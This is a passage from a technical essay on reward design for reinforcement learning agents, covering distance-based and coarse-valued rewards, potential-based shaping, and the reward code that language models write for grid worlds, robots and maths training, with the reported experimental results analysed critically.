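Mirchandani and colleagues wanted to avoid the bicycle's problem in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which the agent follows written instructions. Their agent gets a bonus for completing simple instructions, such as going to the red ball, on the way to a harder one, such as putting the red ball next to the green key. Going to the ball only brings the agent closer to it, and the agent still has to pick it up, carry it and put it down. They give each bonus at most once per episode, and if the agent completes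 the main task, they subtract the bonuses from its last reward, adjusted for discounting. For example, if the agent earned a bonus of 0.2 at step 6 and completed the task at step 20, the deduction would be 0.23. A successful episode therefore has the same return as it would without bonuses. An unsuccessful episode keeps its bonuses, so they have to add up to less than the return for success.

### When finishing is still the best policy

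An agent that stands by the wall may be there for either of two reasons, and they call for different repairs.

With the nearness reward at 0.02, waiting has a higher return than solving the puzzle. The reward has changed the optimum, and longer training will only make the agent better at waiting. With the signed-change reward, solving the puzzle has a return of 0.92 and waiting has a return of 0, so the best policy is still the right one, but the agent may never find it. If the agent walks to the key, picks it up and then stops, its return is −0.29. Until it has solved the puzzle at least once, walking to the key is, in its experience, worse than standing still, so PPO will make those steps less likely. Waiting is then a *local optimum*, a policy with a higher return than similar policies but a lower return than a very different one.

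Better exploration can help an agent escape a local optimum, but it can't fix a reward whose optimum is wrong. Computing the return of a known solution under the same reward function can distinguish the two problems. If that return is higher than the agent's, the agent has failed to explore. Making the nearness reward smaller can turn a wrong optimum into a local one, as with the forward-step reward in the previous section.

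*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied this second kind of failure with a distance reward written by people. The agent received a reward only at the end of each episode. It got 1 if it finished within a set radius of the goal, and otherwise minus its distance from the goal. Every success earns more than every failure, so the best policy is to reach the goal. The experiments used two mazes, one with a point that moves on a plane and a U-shaped one with a simulated four-legged robot. Agents trained with PPO on this reward never reached the goal in either maze, in five runs of each. In the point maze, they consistently learned to use a corridor at the top and got no further.

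Agents without the distance reward also had trouble with the point maze. One method for learning from sparse rewards found the goal in one run out of five, a method that rewards curiosity did no better, and random network distillation never found it. The experiment shows that the distance reward didn't solve a hard exploration problem, but it is weaker evidence that the reward made the problem harder.

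Trott and colleagues' remedy, *Sibling Rivalry*, runs two episodes from the same start with the same goal and uses the end of each one as a place for the other to avoid. An episode that misses the goal g and ends at s, while its sibling ends at s̄, gets

min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, s̄))

In the DoorKey example, suppose both sibling episodes end by the wall, two squares from the goal. Each gets −2. If one instead ends where the agent picks up the key, five squares from the goal and three from where its sibling ended, it gets −5 + 3 = −2. The plain distance reward would have given it −5, so walking to the key no longer lowers the reward. The same is true of any other square, because by the triangle inequality no episode can score below −2 while its sibling ends by the wall.

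They also train on the closer of the two episodes only if it reached the goal or the two ended near each other. This stops the agent from continuing to practise the route into the dead end. Agents trained this way found the goal in every run in both mazes. The method requires repeating the same start and goal, which is easy in a simulator and harder on a real robot.

### A robot arm that learned not to touch the box

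In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm with seven joints to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. Their method stores each attempt and replays it as if the place where the object ended up had been the goal, so a failed attempt becomes a successful example of a different task. With a reward of 0 on success and −1 otherwise, agents trained this way solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

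They then replaced that reward with one based on distance:

r = λ|g − x|ᵖ − |g − x′|ᵖ

Here g is the target, x and x′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and p sets whether the distance is squared. The formula gives a penalty for distance at every step when λ = 0 and a signed-change reward when λ = 1. None of the tested versions solved any of the three tasks, with or without the replay method. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

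Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the reward doesn't match the test for success. In the pushing task, success means that the box ends within 7 cm of the target, but the reward depends on distance throughout the episode and doesn't jump at 7 cm. The second is that the reward penalizes clumsy attempts. If a box 10 cm from its target is knocked 5 cm in a random direction, its average squared distance from the target rises from 100 to 125 cm². An agent early in training therefore loses reward on average by touching the box, and in some of their experiments the agent learned not to touch it at all.

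This is the same problem as in the walk to the key, except that there is no wall. Distance can still be useful in rewards for handling objects. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) limit their claim to the simple forms they tried, and they point out that successful rewards for difficult manipulation tasks were usually more complicated. The reward code that GPT-4 wrote for Xie and colleagues could change form between steps. For instance, it could reward the robot for approaching an object until it had grasped it, and only then reward the object's closeness to its target. As the first section reported, agents trained on that code often matched agents trained on expert rewards.

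### Reaching tasks

A distance reward should work best when nothing is in the way and nothing has to be picked up first. Reacher, one of the MuJoCo tasks in Wang and colleagues' study, meets both conditions, so nearly every move that brings the arm's tip closer to its target is also progress.

For the two reaching tasks, Wang and colleagues changed the prompt to emphasise bonuses for getting closer. On Reacher, the one-shot reward functions raised the average success rate from 65.0% to 77.0%, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A human designer's functions did about as well, averaging 75.4%.

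The reward function also mattered less on Reacher than in the grid worlds. In the experiment that paired each of five generated functions with each of five random seeds, the choice of function accounted for about 19% of the variation on Reacher and 96% on DoorKey-8×8. The Reacher estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 70%, but the pattern is consistent with most ways of rewarding distance working in an open space.

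FetchReach, which uses a seven-joint arm, also has no obstacle, and its agents trained for three times as many episodes. The one-shot functions raised success only from 6.5% to 7.5%, well within the spread between runs, and the human designer's reward reached 8.0%. Since none of these rewards helped much, the measure of progress was probably not the problem. The cause may have been the PPO settings or the amount of training, but the experiment doesn't show which. Even when a reward uses an accurate distance to rank outcomes, the agent still has to learn which movements of the seven joints produce the better ones.

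In the reaching setup, `info` contains positions, distances and a short text that reports events such as "moved closer". A function that gave a bonus each time this text appeared would be an approach-only reward, and an arm could collect it repeatedly by swinging back and forth. Wang and colleagues don't print any code for Reacher or FetchReach, so it isn't clear from the paper whether the language model ever wrote such a function.

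### Distance terms in generated code

There is little controlled evidence on proximity terms in reward functions written by language models. Wang and colleagues do not compare the same function with and without its proximity term, so their results for whole functions can only suggest that the term has an effect.

The DoorKey-8×8 function from the previous section, which gave the agent a bonus for holding the key, comes closest to a test of distance bonuses. After removing that bonus, the language model wrote a version with bonuses for distance and for moving to the right, and raised the one-time bonuses to 0.5. The agent succeeded in 78% of episodes in a probe run, up from 67% for the previous version. The final function dropped the position bonuses and used the agent's position only to detect when the agent had stopped making progress. With that function, the agent reached 99% after full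 training. Success therefore rose both when the model added the distance bonus and when it took the bonus out. But other parts of the function changed both times, and the 78% came from a run of 500 episodes while the 99% came from one of 3,000, so neither increase is strong evidence about the effect of the distance bonus.

A distance term also seems likely to mislead the agent in two other grid worlds: LavaGap, where it has to get past lava to reach the goal, and FourRooms, where it has to find openings between rooms. One-shot reward functions lowered success in both, from 64.4% to 38.2% in LavaGap and from 27.2% to 19.9% in FourRooms. A reward for walking straight at the goal would produce this pattern, but so would many other faults, including the flooding described earlier. In FourRooms, the human designer's reward did even worse than the generated ones, at 17.7%, which suggests that the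 task is hard to shape well.

Xie and colleagues' evidence on robots is similarly indirect. Their robot had to reach a cube, grasp it, place it on another cube and let go, so it could be near the right object at every stage without completing that stage. The robot didn't succeed reliably when trained with reward functions that GPT-4 wrote in a single attempt. Human feedback could raise the success rate from 0% to 100% when the prompt had included a worked example, but it helped less with the weaker functions that GPT-4 had written without one. Xie and colleagues don't trace the failures to a distance term, and a badly timed reward for letting go could equally have caused them.

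The argument that proximity rewards mislead therefore rests mainly on arithmetic, as in the example room, and on experiments with rewards that people wrote. There's no obvious reason an agent would respond differently to the same formula if a language model had written it. But this evidence doesn't show how often language models write harmful proximity rewards.

### Measuring the path instead of the straight line

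A better measure of distance follows a route that the agent can walk. In a grid, *breadth-first search* can measure this distance. The search labels the goal square 0 and every open square next to it 1. It then labels their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and continues outward until it has labelled every square it can reach. Since the search never enters a wall, each label is the length of the shortest walk from that square to the goal.

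In the example room, this changes the agent's starting distance from 2 to 10 if the search treats the door as open. The square by the wall is no longer attractive, because squares nearer the door now have lower labels. The key is still a problem, because walking to it raises the path distance from 10 to 12 before the distance starts to fall. If the search treats the locked door as a wall, there is no route and the starting square gets no label.

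The search can account for the key by using states instead of squares. A state consists of the agent's square and direction, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. The room has 31 open squares, including the doorway, so there are at most 31 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 496 states, which a computer can search in an instant. Actions, including turning, picking up and toggling, link the states. The distance from the start is 20, and it falls by one with every action of the solution. This distance is N. A signed-change reward based on it would encourage the agent to fetch the key from the first turn.

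Training an agent is still useful even though the same search also solves the puzzle in a grid this small, because the agent sees only its 7×7 view and has to learn to act without the map. The search helps during training and isn't needed afterwards.

Robots don't move on a grid, and designers usually can't compute exactly how many steps remain, but they can sometimes approximate the number well. In simulated car racing, for example, a designer can draw a line along the track, project the car's position onto it and reward the distance covered along the line. A car on one side of a hairpin bend then gets no reward for being a few metres from the other side.

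In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) ask a language model for code that estimates progress on each part of a task, such as gripping the handles of a cup and then turning it. The model builds on a small library of helper functions that people write first for each family of tasks. Some of these functions compute distance, so a person has already decided part of what counts as near. Sarukkai and colleagues say that writing a library takes minutes and that one library serves many tasks.

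Wang and colleagues' language model had no such helper in the grid worlds. The only position `info` gives as numbers is the agent's own. To search for a path, the generated code would have to build a map from the agent's partial views, which is far more work than subtracting two coordinates.

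## What goes wrong when rewards take only a few whole-number values

A reward function that can't measure the path to the goal can still count milestones. In DoorKey, the agent could be at level 0 at the start, level 1 when it holds the key, level 2 when the door is open and level 3 when it is through the door. This gives a *coarse-valued reward*, which takes only a few values, often whole numbers, so many different states get the same reward.

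In the example room from the previous section, the 20-action solution raises the level three times, at actions 6, 13 and 15. The last action earns the task reward. The other 16 earn nothing, although each brings the agent one action closer to finishing.

### Actions that all earn the same

Within a level, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another, so it has to wander until it happens to reach the next level. To see how long this takes, picture a corridor with a wall at one end and the next level n squares away. The agent moves forward or back with equal chance, and h(k) is the average number of moves it still needs when it is k squares from the wall. Each move costs 1 and leads to one of the two neighbouring squares, so

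h(k) = 1 + ½h(k − 1) + ½h(k + 1)

At the wall the agent can only move forward, so h(0) = 1 + h(1), and h(n) = 0 at the next level. The solution is h(k) = n² − k², so crossing the whole level takes n² moves on average. A level 5 squares wide takes 25 moves, one 10 squares wide takes 100, and one 20 squares wide takes 400. An untrained DoorKey agent is even slower, because only one of its seven actions moves it forward.

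More levels reduce the number of moves an agent needs. Crossing a corridor of 40 squares takes 1,600 moves if the whole corridor is one level. With four levels of 10 squares, it takes 4 × 100 = 400 moves, if the agent has learned not to fall back from a level it has reached. The widest level adds the most moves, so the total rises to 700 if three of the levels have 5 squares and the fourth has 25. A language model usually places levels at events such as picking up a key, and these can be any distance apart.

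The agent stops wandering once it has crossed into the next level several times. If the crossing earns 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent's network learns to predict 1 for the square at the edge and 0.91 for a square ten moves away, so its predictions rise towards the next level even where the reward is flat. A wide level therefore delays the first success, and the delay may be too long if training is limited to 3,000 episodes.

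A reward with few values can still be useful if the agent's behaviour determines which value it gets. The DoorKey-8×8 function subtracted 0.02 per step after step 512, so from then on every action that didn't finish the puzzle received the same penalty. Wang and colleagues report that in the final version, the language model had replaced this with a penalty for going 60 steps without movement, which is just as coarse but which the agent can avoid by moving.

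### Bonuses larger than the task reward

Whole numbers are convenient in code, but MiniGrid's success reward is never more than 1. Suppose a function gives the agent a reward of 1 for each new level, once per episode. In the example room, the three bonuses are worth 2.71 at the start, and reaching the goal adds 0.80. An agent that walks through the door and then wanders until time runs out gets 77% of the best possible return.

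As with other one-time bonuses, finishing is still the best policy. But finishing now accounts for less than a quarter of the return, which makes it harder to learn, as with the bonus of 10 in the section on small rewards. The problem is the ratio between the bonuses and the task reward. Jenner and colleagues note that multiplying a whole reward function by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal. Bonuses of 1, 2 and 3 would be harmless next to a success reward of 100, but the language model usually can't change the success reward.

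Whole-number penalties can change the best policy, at least for an agent that isn't yet skilled. For example, an agent might get a reward of 0.9 for crossing a room with lava in it and 0 for staying put. With a penalty of 1 for falling in, trying to cross is worthwhile once the agent succeeds in more than 53% of its attempts. With a penalty of 5, the threshold rises to 85%. An agent early in training is well below both thresholds, but the larger penalty trains it more strongly to avoid the lava, so it gets no practice at crossing.

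### Using levels as a potential function

A designer who wants to keep the optimal policies unchanged can use the level as a potential function, with the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the section on small rewards. With Φ equal to the level and γ = 0.99, the agent gets these amounts:

| Step | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at level 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Rise from level 0 to 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 | 0.99 |
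| Rise from level 2 to 3 | 0.99 × 3 − 2 | 0.97 |
| Stay at level 3 | 0.99 × 3 − 3 | −0.03 |
| Fall from level 3 to 2 | 0.99 × 2 − 3 | −1.02 |

For each step the agent stays at a level, it loses (1 − γ) times the level's number, so the penalty grows as the agent gets further into the task. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at level 3 for 33 steps loses 0.99, slightly more than it gained by moving up from level 2. The penalty is the same for all actions that stay within the level, including the ones that lead to the goal.

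The theorem still holds for a potential function that changes in steps, however large the steps are. The optimal policies stay the same as long as every state that ends the episode has a potential of zero. If the agent stays at level 3 forever, the penalties cancel the rewards for climbing, just as they did for holding the key.

The theorem doesn't address how easily the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive conditions under which the agent's earliest experience guides it correctly. They study Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. The first time the agent tries an action, the estimate for that action should go up if the potential rises and down if the potential falls. If the estimates start at zero, a rise in potential should therefore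 earn a positive reward, and staying at the same potential should earn zero or less. The whole-number levels meet these conditions.

But the higher levels exceed the goal reward, so the agent is penalized for stepping into the goal, as in the earlier section. From level 3, that step earns 0.97 − 3 = −2.03. Scaling the levels down to 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 fixes this. The rise to the top level then earns 0.29, staying there earns −0.009, and the final step earns 0.07. But each level still covers the same range of states, so the agent wanders within it for just as long.

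Even small amounts can affect whether an agent learns the optimal policy in a given number of steps. Müller and Kudenko tested agents in an open grid with γ = 0.95 and a potential based on the distance to the goal. They started the agents' estimates at −1, 0 or 1, and added a constant to the shaping reward on every step that didn't end the episode. The theorem covers this constant too, so it can't change the optimal policy. But only the agents whose constant matched their starting estimates learned that policy within 250,000 steps. For estimates that started at 1, the right constant was 0.05 per step. Agents that use neural networks seem less sensitive to the constant. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, shaping helped with any constant of zero or below, and the exact value hardly mattered.

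Levels also have an advantage over a smooth potential. If a step raises the potential by δ, its shaping reward is negative whenever

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

Suppose γ = 0.99 and a potential rises evenly from 0 to 0.9 along a path of 200 steps. Each step adds 0.0045 to the potential, and from about halfway the agent gets a small penalty for every correct step. If the potential uses whole-number levels instead, a rise of one level earns a positive reward from any level below 99.

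### Rewarding rare progress

The main experiment on coarse measures of progress is ProgressCounts, which Sarukkai and colleagues published in October 2024. In it, a language model writes code that estimates progress on each part of a task. For SwingCup, in which two robot hands grip a cup by its handles and turn it, GPT-4 Turbo chose to measure progress first by the average distance from the hands to the handles, and then by the angle still to turn. It also stated whether each number should go up or down.

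A fixed rule, rather than the model, turns the numbers into a reward. It estimates each number's range from the data, divides the range into bins, and adds the bin numbers together. On top of the task reward, the agent gets a bonus proportional to 1/√c, where c counts the visits to the bin just reached. Before scaling, the bonus for a bin is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus for reaching a rarely visited stage of the task than for staying at a familiar one, and nobody has to decide how much each stage is worth.

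Sarukkai and colleagues tested this on Bi-DexHands, a set of 20 simulated tasks for two robot hands that Ma and colleagues had also used for Eureka. They had the model write four progress functions per task and kept the one whose agent succeeded most often. The average success rate across the tasks was 0.59. Eureka, which tried 80 reward functions per task, averaged 0.56 in its published results.

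They then changed one part at a time. One variant used the same progress functions but rewarded the agent with the sum of the progress numbers. Another kept the counting but sorted states into bins with SimHash, a general-purpose method that uses no knowledge of the task.

| Task | Counts over progress bins | Summed progress as reward | Counts over generic bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
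| Kettle | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BottleCap | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| DoorOpenOutward | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| GraspAndPlace | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| CatchUnderarm | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

The gap between 0.59 and 0.45 is less reliable than it looks. The ProgressCounts figures are averages of five training runs, but each figure for the two variants comes from a single run. Kettle, BottleCap and DoorOpenOutward account for almost nine tenths of the gap. On the other 17 tasks, the averages are 0.53 and 0.50. (A fuller table in the same paper gives ProgressCounts 0.99 on Kettle instead of 0.83, and the overall average fits the higher figure, but the variant scored zero either way.) The choice of progress functions may also have favoured the counts, since the ones used seem to be those that worked best with counting.

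On CatchUnderarm, where one hand throws an object to the other, the summed reward did better. The progress function there is the object's distance from its target, so a proximity reward makes sense. On BottleCap and DoorOpenOutward, generic bins did as well as the progress bins, so counting seems to have been enough without any measure of progress. On GraspAndPlace, the reverse was true.

None of these results compares a reward of three or four levels with a finer one. The rule uses 20 bins for the first part of a two-part task and 1,000 for the second. ProgressCounts is coarse in that it replaces a full description of the hands and objects with one or two numbers. Changing the 1,000 bins to 500 or 2,000 had no consistent effect on three tasks. Making the bonus ten times larger or smaller also made little difference, except on CatchUnderarm, where a tenth of the usual bonus lowered success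 from 0.76 to 0.40.

Sarukkai and colleagues also tested the counts in MiniGrid, using 50 bins and measuring progress along paths through the maze. They used the counts in place of random network distillation inside a more elaborate exploration method. On the hardest maze, the agents needed 29 million steps to reach the target reward, compared with 72 million with the original method.

### When the language model set the thresholds

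In one ablation, Sarukkai and colleagues tested a measure with very few values. They removed the fixed rule and asked the language model to write the bins itself. Success on SwingCup fell from 0.97 to 0.00.

The reason is in the code, which checks whether each hand is within 0.05 of its handle and whether the cup is within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target angle. It multiplies the three results, giving 1,000 if all three conditions are met and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gets no credit for gripping one handle or for turning the cup most of the way. The angle test is also stricter than the task's own, which accepts an error of up to 0.785 radians (45 degrees), so an agent could complete the task without ever leaving bin 0.

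Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the failure to wrong guesses about the relevant range of values. But multiplying the conditions made those guesses much more harmful, because one threshold that is too strict cancels the credit for meeting the other conditions. Adding the three results instead would have given four reward levels with the same thresholds. On the other two tasks in this test, the model's own bins did as well as the fixed rule, with 0.76 on CatchUnderarm and 0.92 on DoorCloseOutward.

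In a further test, the prompt omitted the helper functions for measuring distance and rotation. CatchUnderarm fell from 0.76 to 0.00, while the other two tasks lost only a little. The language model had added the object's speed as a second measure of progress, with a comment about catching it softly. The fixed rule gives the last measure the most bins, so the agent was mostly collecting bonuses for unusual speeds rather than for progress toward a catch.

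### Stepped bonuses in training a language model

The same kind of reward also appears outside games and robots. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to solve grade-school maths problems. They had a larger model, Kimi K2, write 50 candidate reward functions in five rounds, and gave it a ranking of the earlier candidates before each new round. They trained the small model for 500 steps with each candidate, added to three fixed rewards for the right answer and the right format.

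The training algorithm samples four answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When a reward takes only a few values, all four answers can easily get the same value from it, and then that reward doesn't affect which of them the algorithm reinforces.

They ranked the candidates by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts both wrong and unreadable answers against the model. The three fixed rewards alone gave 0.609, and the best candidate raised this to 0.787. Three candidates were disasters:

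| What the candidate rewarded | F1 |
|---|---|
| +5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, less for longer correct reasoning | 0.059 |
| −1 if the correct answer appears in the reasoning, +1 if it doesn't | 0.105 |
| +3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, −1 otherwise | 0.172 |

Ahmadi and colleagues blame aggressive penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. The last two candidates have such penalties, but the first rewards only correct answers, and it did worst. They suggest that the brevity bonus dominated training before the model had learned to solve any problems. This isn't entirely convincing, because the same model reached 44% accuracy after the same number of steps with the fixed rewards alone, so correct answers can't have been very rare. Once accuracy had fallen to 3%, the model hardly ever earned the +5, so its final behaviour was poor even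 by the standard of its own reward, which suggests that something went wrong during training.

Coarse reward values explain some of the failure with the length limits. Reasoning of 401 characters gets the same −1 as reasoning of 4,000, and 4 less than reasoning of 399. The fixed rewards give 3 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one, a difference of 4.5. Going over the limit is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by 4/4.5, or 89 percentage points, which it does for hardly any problem. A penalty that grew slowly with length, or a smaller drop at the limit, would have made longer reasoning worthwhile on more of the hard problems.

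The penalty for stating the answer discourages sound reasoning, because a worked solution normally arrives at the answer by the end. The model learned to avoid writing the correct number and then guess. Coarseness doesn't explain this, since a finer penalty, say 0.1 for each mention, would have encouraged the same behavior.

The successful candidates show that neither coarseness nor the lack of a correctness check is enough to ruin a reward. The best one gives 3 for three or more lines of reasoning, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for none, regardless of the answer. Four of the top ten rewards also do not depend on the answer. Eight of the top ten use three or more levels, and none of the failures is obviously coarser than those eight. A reward's success seems to depend on whether the behaviour that earns the bonus is correlated with solving the problem. Correct solutions had 6.5 lines on average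 and wrong ones 5.5, so a reward for writing more lines does little harm, at least in 500 steps.

One bad stepped bonus can still ruin a mixture. When the researchers combined five randomly chosen candidates with the fixed rewards, one of the five was the +5 bonus for brevity, and F1 fell to 0.047. All these results come from one small model and one set of maths problems, and the researchers repeated training with different seeds only for their best combination.

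### Asking a language model whether the agent made progress

The coarsest measure of progress has only two values, yes and no. In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could measure progress this way without writing code. The model is given the state before and after an action, and classifies whether the agent has just reached a subgoal. Each yes would give the agent a reward of 1, the same reward as for completing the task.

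The test used 256 single steps from a key-and-door puzzle in MiniHack, which displays the game as text. A human annotator found that 171 of the steps reached a subgoal, either picking up the key or unlocking the door, and 85 didn't. When the prompt named these two subgoals and showed the full screen, Llama 3 70B correctly labelled only 85 of the 171 steps that reached a subgoal, but it mislabelled just 3 of the 85 that didn't.

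When the models had to choose the subgoals themselves, Llama 3 70B had the highest score, with an F1 of 0.82. It correctly credited 165 of the 171 steps that reached a subgoal, but also credited 66 of the 85 that didn't. Its F1 was high despite these errors because two thirds of the test steps reached a subgoal, so crediting every step would have scored 0.80.

In real training, few steps reach a subgoal. If one in a hundred did, the same error rates would produce about 80 false rewards for every true one, and the false ones would overwhelm the task reward. Naming the subgoals in the prompt would lower the ratio to about seven to one. Some of the errors may only be disagreements, since the models often counted things like walking to an object as subgoals and the annotator didn't. Newer models may also be more accurate. Pignatelli and colleagues didn't train an agent on these judgements, so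 the effect on learning is an estimate.

### Keeping only the sign

If language models are bad at choosing amounts, a system can simply ignore the amounts they choose. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, did this for agents that play Minecraft. GPT-4 writes two functions. One, called *sparse*, covers success and disasters such as death, and the other, *dense*, covers progress along the way. The system keeps only whether each result is positive, negative or zero:

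R = 1 × sgn(sparse) + 0.1 × sgn(dense)

The reward can therefore take only nine values, from −1.1 to 1.1. Li and colleagues say they limited the values so that GPT-4 could concentrate on the situations the reward has to cover instead of adjusting numbers.

This rule limits the size of a single bonus, but not how much the bonuses add up to. The discount factor was 0.99, so an agent that earns 0.1 on every step can collect a discounted total of 10. That total is ten times the reward for success, and the bonus is ten times the threshold for flooding from the earlier section. The first reward function for finding diamonds went wrong in a related way. It rewarded movement, and the agent moved back and forth. GPT-4 then rewrote it to reward visiting new places. A later version penalised having lava in view, and the agent learned to look up or down to keep the lava off the screen.

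The amounts each function adds and subtracts also still matter. If *dense* adds 2 for exploring and subtracts 1 for nearby lava, the total is positive and the agent gets 0.1, the same reward it would get without the lava.

Rewarding only the sign of a change in distance can create a loophole. For finding a tree, GPT-4 wrote a reward of 0.1 for each step closer and a penalty of 0.1 for each step away, regardless of the step's length. An agent that approaches in ten short steps and retreats the same distance in one long step therefore gains 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 each time. If the reward were proportional to the change in distance, going back and forth would earn nothing overall. Li and colleagues don't report an agent exploiting this loophole, and their agents reached the tree in 73.4% of attempts, compared with 4.3% with the sparse reward alone.

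They also found diamonds in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 38.9% before this training, when the agent had learned by imitating recorded play. These results show that a reward with nine values can work well in a complicated game, but not that the sign rule was responsible. The experiments that tested parts of the system removed the steps that review and revise the code, but didn't compare signs with amounts chosen by GPT-4.

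### Why levels may still suit a language model

The argument for coarse values, as Sarukkai and colleagues' project page puts it, is that language models consistently pick out the features that matter for a task but struggle to combine them into an effective reward. On the two-handed tasks, Eureka had to try 48 reward functions to match the human-written ones, while ProgressCounts needed only four progress functions to beat them.

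Levels are easier for a language model to write correctly than a weighted sum of distances and bonuses. For DoorKey, the model only has to put the key before the door and the door before the goal, and it is unlikely to get that order wrong. With a weighted sum, it also has to estimate how large each term will be in practice, often for an environment it has never run.

But this advantage depends on where the levels come from. Code can check directly whether an agent holds a key, but whether it grips a cup "well enough" depends on a distance threshold. On SwingCup, the model had to guess that threshold, just as it would have had to guess a weight. Running and hopping have no natural milestones, so levels for HalfCheetah or Hopper would have to be thresholds on speed. A model that can't judge how much to reward a speed may also be unable to judge which speeds the robot can reach.

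## What the written code assumes about the environment without saying so

Most lines of reward code make unstated assumptions about the environment. A speed threshold, for example, assumes that the robot can reach that speed. When such an assumption is false, the agent may never receive a bonus that was meant to guide it, or it may collect reward for behavior the designer didn't intend.

The table groups these assumptions by subject. GPT-4 wrote the second and third lines for Xie and colleagues' simulated robots (the second is shortened here). The other three are illustrative examples for MiniGrid.

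| Subject | Line of code | Assumption | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of actions and fields | `if action == 1: total += 0.02` | Action 1 moves the agent to the right | Turning on the spot |
| Units and range of values | `if dist_ee_to_handle < 0.1: stage_reward += 2` | A gripper within 10 cm of a handle is close enough to use it | Hovering near the handle |
| Which variables matter | `reward_flip = abs(self.hopper.foot_joint.angular_velocity)` | A fast-turning foot joint means a flip | Waggling the foot |
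| Order of subgoals | `if state["had_key"] and not has_key: total -= 0.3` | The agent needs the key until the end | Never letting go of the key |
| What counts as success | `if terminated: total += 1` | An episode ends early only at the goal | Walking into lava |

In MiniGrid, action 1 turns the agent right without moving it. An agent that turns forever collects a discounted return of 2.0 from the first line at γ = 0.99, as much as the forward-step reward gave for walking forever.

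The penalty in the fourth line does no harm in DoorKey, where the agent has no reason to drop the key. In UnlockPickup, the agent has to pick up a box behind the door, but MiniGrid lets it carry only one object at a time. If it drops the key beside the box, turns back and picks up the box, it is penalized on three steps, for a total of 0.9. This nearly cancels the reward for success, so the agent gains almost nothing by completing the task.

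In LavaGap, an episode also ends when the agent steps into lava. With the fifth line, an agent one step from lava and six steps from the goal earns 1 for stepping into the lava and about 1.85 for reaching the goal, so reaching the goal is still the best policy. But an untrained agent will find the lava long before it finds the goal, and may keep stepping into the lava instead of learning to reach the goal.

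A false assumption doesn't always do damage. The foot-joint line comes from the function for a backflip by a one-legged robot, where GPT-4 wrote in a comment that rotation around this joint "means a flip is happening". Because the code takes the absolute value of the speed, it rewards forward rotation as much as backward rotation. The function also subtracts 100 whenever the top of the robot is lower than 1.25, to penalize touching the ground with anything but the foot, so a robot that only crouches could get the penalty too. Yet the researchers judged all 100 of the trained robot's attempts successful. A reader can see what a single line assumes, but the effect depends on the other terms and on what the robot can do.

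Omissions from a single reward function can both slow learning and speed it up. GPT-4 wrote a function for opening a door with a worked example in the prompt. The function had no term for the change in the door's position, and Xie and colleagues attribute to this the robot's slower learning than with code written without the example. The function also had no final stage in which the robot steadies the door. They say this omission led to faster learning than with the expert's function, although the robot finished the task in a slightly different way.

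### How often the code doesn't fit the interface

The only count of interface errors comes from Xie and colleagues' 2023 paper. They had GPT-4 write 20 reward functions for each of 10 ManiSkill2 tasks, 10 with no example in the prompt and 10 with one example, and read all 200 by hand. GPT-4 received no error messages during this test, so the count covers only its first attempts.

| Type of error | Without an example | With an example |
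|---|---|---|
| Using an attribute that belongs to another class | 6% | 4% |
| Inventing an attribute that doesn't exist | 3% | 2% |
| Wrong syntax or mismatched array shapes | 3% | 3% |
| Importing the wrong package function | 1% | 1% |
| Runs without error | 87% | 90% |

Xie and colleagues report an overall error rate of around 10%. Of the 23 faulty functions GPT-4 wrote, 15 misused or invented an attribute, even though the prompt listed the classes and their attributes.

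The last row of the table counts functions that run, whether or not they reward the right thing. GPT-4's function for stacking one cube on another shows how much this leaves out. After a person complained that the robot never let go of the cube, GPT-4 added a line that gives 3 if the robot isn't holding the cube and −3 if it is. But it put the line inside a branch that runs only while the robot is holding the cube, so the robot can never earn the 3. Python runs this without complaint. In the same revision, the variable `success` became true for a cube that the robot is still gripping, although the instruction requires the robot to release it. (The robot did get a further bonus for releasing it, and began to complete the task some of the time.)

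Whether an invented name causes a crash depends on how the environment supplies its data. Xie and colleagues' prompts describe objects, and Python raises an error if the code reads an attribute that an object doesn't have. Wang and colleagues supply a dictionary, which generated code usually reads with a method that accepts a default value. The line `info.get("door_open", False)` runs without error even if no field called `door_open` exists. It returns `False` at every step, so the agent never gets a bonus for opening the door.

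### What a fuller description removes

Wang and colleagues found two kinds of interface error in functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from a basic prompt, which only summarised the interface. Some functions assigned the wrong meaning to an action number, and some used `info` fields that the prompt didn't document. The prompt for rewriting a function warns against the first error by stating that 0 turns the agent left, 2 moves it forward, and the numbers aren't compass directions. The audit was qualitative, so it doesn't give an error rate for the basic prompt.

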